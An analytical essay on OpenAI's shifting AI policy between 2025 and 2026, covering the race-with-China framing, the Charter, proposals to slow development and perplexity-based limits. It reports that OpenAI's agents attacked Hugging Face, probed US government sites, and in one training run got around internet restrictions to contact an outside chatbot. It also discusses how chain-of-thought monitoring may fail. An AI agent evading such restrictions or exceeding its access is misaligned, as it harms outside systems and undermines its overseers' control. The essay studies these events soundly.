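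A weaker version of the claim does not depend on there being a Chinese project, because the race story can harm cooperation even if nobody fully believes it. Samm Sacks, a policy researcher, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by describing a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant told the meeting that the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. In June 2026 Cambridge University's Bennett School of Public Policy published *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, a collection of essays on the subject. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the contributors thought the arms-race framing was powerful more because it could be self-fulfilling than because it was accurate.

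Most of this evidence is plausible reasoning and individual accounts. Nobody has shown that American statements caused China to spend more on AI, and their effect would be hard to separate from that of the chip restrictions, which directly harmed Chinese companies. OpenAI was also one of many to invoke a race with China. Transformer traces that story to 2017 and describes how Meta, defence contractors and Biden's officials used it. The sources are not entirely disinterested either, since Transformer's main funder has close links to Anthropic, and Ó hÉigeartaigh appears both as a co-author and as an authority. Hostile language has not ruled out contact between the two governments, which were reportedly considering official talks on AI in spring 2026.

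However, OpenAI played a larger part in these events than an ordinary company. It was the best-known AI developer, and Lehane mentioned China more than 30 times in the March 2025 submission. In August 2025 Brockman helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour the AI industry. The fund opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". OpenAI could have asked Washington to pursue both American leadership and the Charter's "global community", but Lehane asked for cooperation with allies and the exclusion of China.

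### The March 2025 requests and the Charter's principles

The Charter has four principles, and OpenAI's requests fit some of them much better than others. In the table, "compatible" means a request would probably help OpenAI follow a principle, "in tension" means it would probably make this harder, and "neutral" means it would have little effect or effects that roughly cancel out. The test for long-term safety is whether a request would improve precautions or leave more time for them.

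The judgments about infrastructure and exports are the most open to dispute. More computing power could also support safety research, and keeping advanced chips from China could lengthen the American lead. Neither proposal set aside computing power or lead time for precautions, so the table does not treat these benefits as certain.

| Request | Broadly distributed benefits | Long-term safety | Technical leadership | Cooperative orientation |
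|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary federal testing and shared information about threats | Neutral: testing does not decide who gains from AI | Compatible: laboratories could find dangerous abilities sooner | Neutral: little effect on capabilities | Compatible: companies and government would develop standards together |
| Protection from state laws on frontier models | In tension: the public could lose legal remedies | In tension: binding rules would give way to voluntary ones | Compatible: lower legal costs and fewer delays | Neutral: closer work with Washington, less with the states |
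| Easier exports to allies, none to China | In tension: more countries would gain access, but people in China would have none | Neutral: a longer lead might buy time, but nothing reserves it for safety | Compatible: more customers and weaker foreign rivals | In tension: a group of allies would take the place of a global community |
| Fair use for AI training | In tension: authors would bear a cost without a promised share of the gains | Neutral: access to data does not determine how carefully companies test | Compatible: more training data at lower cost | In tension: Washington would resist other countries' copyright rules |
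| Faster permits, power lines and public finance | Compatible: more capacity could make AI cheaper, though taxpayers would share the risk | In tension: development would speed up without added precautions | Compatible: frontier models need the computing power | Neutral: allies would share standards in order to compete with China |
| Computing power for public universities | Compatible: people outside the large companies could do advanced research | Compatible: academics could study the safety of larger models | Neutral: companies would give up some capacity | Compatible: universities would become stronger partners |
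| Faster federal purchasing | Compatible: public services could improve | Neutral: the shorter checks concern data security, not AGI | Compatible: a large new customer would help pay for research | Neutral: the change is mainly administrative |
| Custom models for classified work | In tension: one government's security services would gain power | In tension: secrecy would keep out independent researchers | Compatible: the government would pay for specialised models | In tension: developers could not share the results abroad |

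## How do OpenAI's 2026 calls to slow down compare with the pledge?

In 2025 OpenAI did not propose using the American lead to take extra precautions. In 2026 its leaders began to argue for pacing, which means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up. Pacing and the 2018 pledge both respond to the danger that the last stage of development will leave too little time for precautions. Under the pledge, OpenAI would stop competing at that stage, whereas pacing would slow all the competitors.

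### From a global body to a slowdown

On 13 May 2026, hours before Trump met Chinese president Xi Jinping, Lehane said that OpenAI would support a US-led global governance body for AI that included China. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), he thought America could use its lead to create a governance system that made AI safer. In March 2025 he had treated the lead as something to defend, and now he also saw it as a way to get an agreement. But he was answering a question about the summit, and he committed OpenAI only to political support.

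The main headings of OpenAI's public policy agenda, published on 3 June, cover safety, resilience, infrastructure and energy, and none mentions China or a race. OpenAI did address competition between countries in a blueprint for federal law released that month. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, quotes its warning that AI systems which speed up AI development would "increase competitive pressures among developers and nations". OpenAI treated the race as a hazard in that passage but still wanted the United States to keep its advantage in computing power. It also proposed mandatory evaluations of the most capable models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Under the proposal, the Center could recommend changes but not block a release, and federal law would override state laws on the same risks.

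In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's later policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, cited the attack as a reason for stronger safety standards across the industry and made pacing one of the company's three policy aims. OpenAI wanted the leading laboratories to act together while governments changed the laboratories' incentives and helped monitor them. It promised concrete proposals "soon".

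On September 6, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay called *An Alien Mind*. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), he urged "extreme caution" and voluntary slowdowns until laboratories had common safety standards. OpenAI reported the same day that its AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday, as Constantin (2026) notes in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*.

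A few days later OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates". The request went well beyond the voluntary programme that Lehane had proposed in 2025. A model could presumably fail at such a gate, a decision that the June blueprint had not allowed the Center to make.

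Altman set out his own position on 14 September. He warned that AI could go very badly if people lost control of the future to it or if power became concentrated in one person or company, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, and said pacing did not mean stopping. He reportedly took his message about human control to the UN Security Council later that month. He also said that OpenAI would place outside evaluators in its development teams, one of the few steps it could take without anyone else's agreement. By early December OpenAI had announced that it was allowing them in some form.

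On 21 September OpenAI returned to the international question in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which has a section headed "The United States should lead". According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*, OpenAI suggested working through existing networks that include India, Japan, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Singapore and South Korea. China was not named, although the list was not meant to be complete. OpenAI said the standards would not automatically create licences or compulsory reviews before release. This is compatible with asking Congress for such reviews, but it leaves every other country free to do without them.

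The next day an OpenAI executive described communication between the United States and China as a "starting place", according to *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the US working with China on AI* (Capelouto, 2026). OpenAI had proposed no talks with Beijing in 2025. It now welcomed them, but still expected the United States to write the first draft of the rules.

In the September proposal, OpenAI also said that fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without people, was not happening and that nobody should pursue it unless it could be done safely. But the first of the three goals it listed was to build an automated AI researcher and use it to work on alignment. OpenAI was asking for limits on automated AI research while also wanting to use it, and its distinction between its own plan and fully autonomous self-improvement depends on keeping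 people involved.

### The September pause

OpenAI stopped some of its own work that month. It said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. This covered developing the models and running them with access to other software. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) traced the decision to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. AP linked it to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

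In the same month, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6 Astra's successor, which had done worse on safety tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Exame cites. By early December, however, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi, in *AI #197*, called the latest frontier model.

By OpenAI's own assessment, the pause came at a "real competitive cost", and this is easy to believe. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI was about seven weeks ahead of Anthropic in September. If Anthropic had kept up its usual pace, a month's pause would have used up more than half of that lead. OpenAI took this risk even though no law or agreement required its rivals to pause too.

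This makes the pause better evidence of restraint than any of the statements. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would keep the pledge, because the pause was a response to a failure of OpenAI's own controls rather than to a rival's progress. A company whose agents break into other people's systems has legal and commercial reasons to stop them. OpenAI also intended to resume, and the pause did not require it to help a competitor.

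### Perplexity as a yardstick

On 22 November Pachocki proposed a way to decide when everyone should slow down. In Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage and, before each new token, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, … up to p_N, its log-perplexity is

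L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

and its perplexity is e^L. Lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, so it would be as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki thinks this number matters because pretraining, which trains a model to predict a huge quantity of text, produces most of its intelligence, and later techniques mainly draw that intelligence out. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* summarises the abilities OpenAI saw at different scores. The middle column converts each score into the typical probability the model assigned to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

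| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Not yet reached; Pachocki expects new abilities but does not know which |

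Small differences in the score went with large differences in what the models could do, and Pachocki stressed that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which score. He also thought that as early as 2027, AI might drive improvements in pretraining faster than researchers could improve their monitoring. He therefore wanted developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they reached a specific safety milestone.

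According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should apply. Altman endorsed Pachocki's essay and linked it to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies had signed on 29 September. The accord relies on self-regulation, and Trump described it as "morally binding", not legally enforceable, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. The essay therefore did not commit OpenAI to any limit, but the company published scores it had kept private. Pachocki acknowledged that the scores gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress.

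Scores are hard to compare between companies because each divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If one company's system splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other's splits it into 120, their models score 0.90 and 0.75 per token. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple limit per token would restrict Anthropic first. Three OpenAI employees, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, replied that OpenAI had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference was not hard.

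They are probably right about the arithmetic, since developers could measure the loss per word or per character. The lack of a common test text is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI's scores come from a fixed sample of its internal code, according to Exame, and the company is unlikely to share that sample with rivals. Any replacement would have to stay secret, because a model trained on it would predict it too well.

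Perplexity also leaves out everything after pretraining, which is a more serious problem. thezvi (2026) observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training, including the methods that taught models to reason at length. A limit set a little beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of this progress. According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki has the same reservation and says that written-out reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without reducing its perplexity. He also says that nobody knows the lowest possible score. As models get closer to it, smaller improvements will represent larger gains in intelligence, so evenly spaced limits would become too lenient.

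Zach Stein-Perlman, in a reply to Davidmanheim, thought perplexity was a poor basis for pacing even if nobody cheated. He argued that a laboratory that stops at a certain capability can keep finding better training methods, which it could use as soon as the limit ended or which China might steal. He preferred limits on computing power, or compulsory delays before companies use new models. But a company can also get more out of the same computing power. For this reason an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" in a personal post that thezvi quotes, but was not certain it was the right measure for pacing. The best rule may need both measures, which Pachocki's phrase "other measurements" would allow.

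### The statement of 30 November

Eight days later Altman and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, which made Pachocki's proposal company policy. They set out two principles for standards that all frontier developers would share.

The first is that there should be limits on how much more intelligent than people superintelligence becomes. Pachocki had wanted developers to wait until monitoring caught up. Altman and Brockman went further, writing that something vastly beyond human understanding might be beyond human control even if developers aligned it perfectly. People may be unable to follow even an aligned system's reasoning or notice when it has made a mistake. In his accompanying post, which NDTV Profit reproduced, Altman said the limits could rise as safety measures improved and people became more capable. He expected society to decide soon how much smarter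 than people AI should become.

Perplexity can be used to rank models against one another, but somebody would still have to judge which score is too far above human ability, and OpenAI did not specify one.

The second principle is that developers must demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each in a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI wants perplexity and other evaluations to define the thresholds, and it wants the criteria for passing the first one to focus on monitorability, meaning whether people can still tell what a model is doing and why. Developers now rely heavily on reading the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Pachocki expects this method to become less reliable as models improve, and he gave developing a successor as an example of a milestone. Under such a rule, a company whose next model would cross the threshold would first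 have to show that the new method worked.

OpenAI acknowledged that interpreting the standards would "inevitably require some degree of judgment", according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. The Charter had the same problem, since OpenAI did not say who would decide whether a rival was careful enough. Shared standards could reduce the problem by giving the decision to someone other than the company that wants to proceed, but Altman and Brockman did not say who that would be.

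They also wrote that developers must keep competing "commercially and nationally", and that they believed in an industry where many companies could succeed, "rather than a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner". In 2018 OpenAI had been prepared to help another project win. If it now objects to a sole winner, it has a new reason not to assist a leading rival, because doing so would make that outcome more likely. The Charter already contained this tension, since it also promised not to concentrate power unduly, and in 2026 OpenAI favored having several competitors.

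OpenAI's strongest statement was that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future. It called on every frontier laboratory to make the same commitment. Unlike the pledge, this commitment would apply even if OpenAI were in the lead. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether its own system threatened human control, and it set no test that would require it to stop.

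### Three ways of dealing with a race

| | Stop-and-assist pledge (2018) | Race-to-lead advocacy (2024–2025) | Pacing (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | OpenAI | The US government, with American companies | All frontier developers, with governments supporting common standards |
| On what condition | A value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to AGI before OpenAI does | China threatens to take the lead | Models reach an agreed threshold before developers have shown sufficient safeguards |
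| Alone or with others | OpenAI can stop alone, but assisting needs the other project's consent | With American allies | Together, although OpenAI paused alone in September |
| What happens to a rival in front | OpenAI stops competing with it and helps it | American companies try to overtake it if it is Chinese | It waits at the threshold under the same rules, and OpenAI may catch up |
| How it treats China | The Charter does not mention it | As an adversary to outcompete and deny advanced chips | As a competitor that might join a US-led body |

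Pacing suits the present industry better than the pledge because a common limit gives every company time, even when several are close together. Developers would not have to work out which of them was most likely to build AGI, or whether the leader shared their values. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader skips precautions because a rival could overtake it by skipping more. An enforced limit would prevent rivals from overtaking that way near the threshold, even if the companies still disliked losing to one another.

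But the pledge has one practical advantage, since OpenAI can stop without waiting for anyone. A company that supports pacing can keep going at full speed while others negotiate and still truthfully say it wants limits. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Anthropic took two steps alone on the day of OpenAI's statement. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. OpenAI had also acted alone when it paused in September, but its November statement relied mainly on other companies agreeing.

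OpenAI's 2026 calls to slow down also leave out the pledge's promise to assist another project. The closest OpenAI came to it that year was in *Our principles*, where Altman wrote that he expected periods of working with "other AGI efforts". In September, Lehane told journalists that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's DeepMind had been working on a safety framework for several weeks, but he gave no details, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). Lawyers have warned that courts could treat coordination between the leading laboratories as an illegal agreement to restrict output. Amodei suggested that the government consider an exemption from competition law, but Lehane thought none was necessary.

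China remains the hardest problem for a slowdown. Trump rejects one because he thinks it would let China get ahead. OpenAI could answer that a large enough American lead leaves time to wait, so its requests for chips and electricity might support a slowdown. But that time would still run out if China did not join. In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed a limit on how fast frontier capability could grow, but did not say how to bring in countries that refused. In May 2026 Lehane at least named the country whose agreement mattered most, but OpenAI has not explained what America should do if China declines.

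### Doubts about OpenAI's motives

Some critics think the calls for restraint serve the companies making them. Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI developer Cohere, argued that safety rules written by the leading laboratories could preserve their lead, InfoCom reported. This is plausible for audits and paperwork, which cost a small company proportionately more. It is less convincing for a limit that stops only the most capable models, because that gives smaller developers time to catch up. Lehane argued in defence that working together helped companies put safety first.

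Landymore mocked Altman for worrying about a pace that he helps to set. The criticism is fair to a point, but OpenAI argues that stopping alone would punish the more careful company, and that shared standards would let developers make progress without putting cautious ones at a disadvantage. The September pause shows that OpenAI can sometimes accept such a disadvantage, but wants its rivals to accept it too.

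The timing gave critics another reason for suspicion. On 4 November, the day after Democrats won control of Congress in elections where data centres had become an issue, Lehane published an essay called *2028*. *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election* (Jolyen, 2026) reports that he called for enforceable safety standards, independent assessments and ways to shut down dangerous systems. He also defended building more data centres as necessary to compete with China. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies, questioned OpenAI's support for stronger standards because it had opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. Key4biz's *Vittoria dei Democratici e rivolta contro i data center* (2026) adds that Brennan contrasted the essay with the company's emphasis in 2025 on faster development and fewer regulatory obstacles. OpenAI gave TechCrunch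 no further comment.

The election may have affected Lehane's tone, but it cannot explain the change in policy. OpenAI had asked Congress for mandatory rules eight weeks earlier, when Republicans controlled both chambers, and it kept asking for limits that Trump opposed. The attack on Hugging Face explains the change better because it gave the company direct experience of losing control of its own agents.

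OpenAI's political spending fits the new policy less well. The company nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending to $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Big AI is Blitzing Washington*, an opinion article critical of the industry. The article also reports that Leading the Future, a fund Brockman helped launch that it calls an opponent of regulation, had raised $140 million. That money came before the September statements. But Brockman has since signed a call for shared limits on superintelligence, and unless the fund starts supporting candidates who would enact such limits, he will be paying to elect people who may vote against them.
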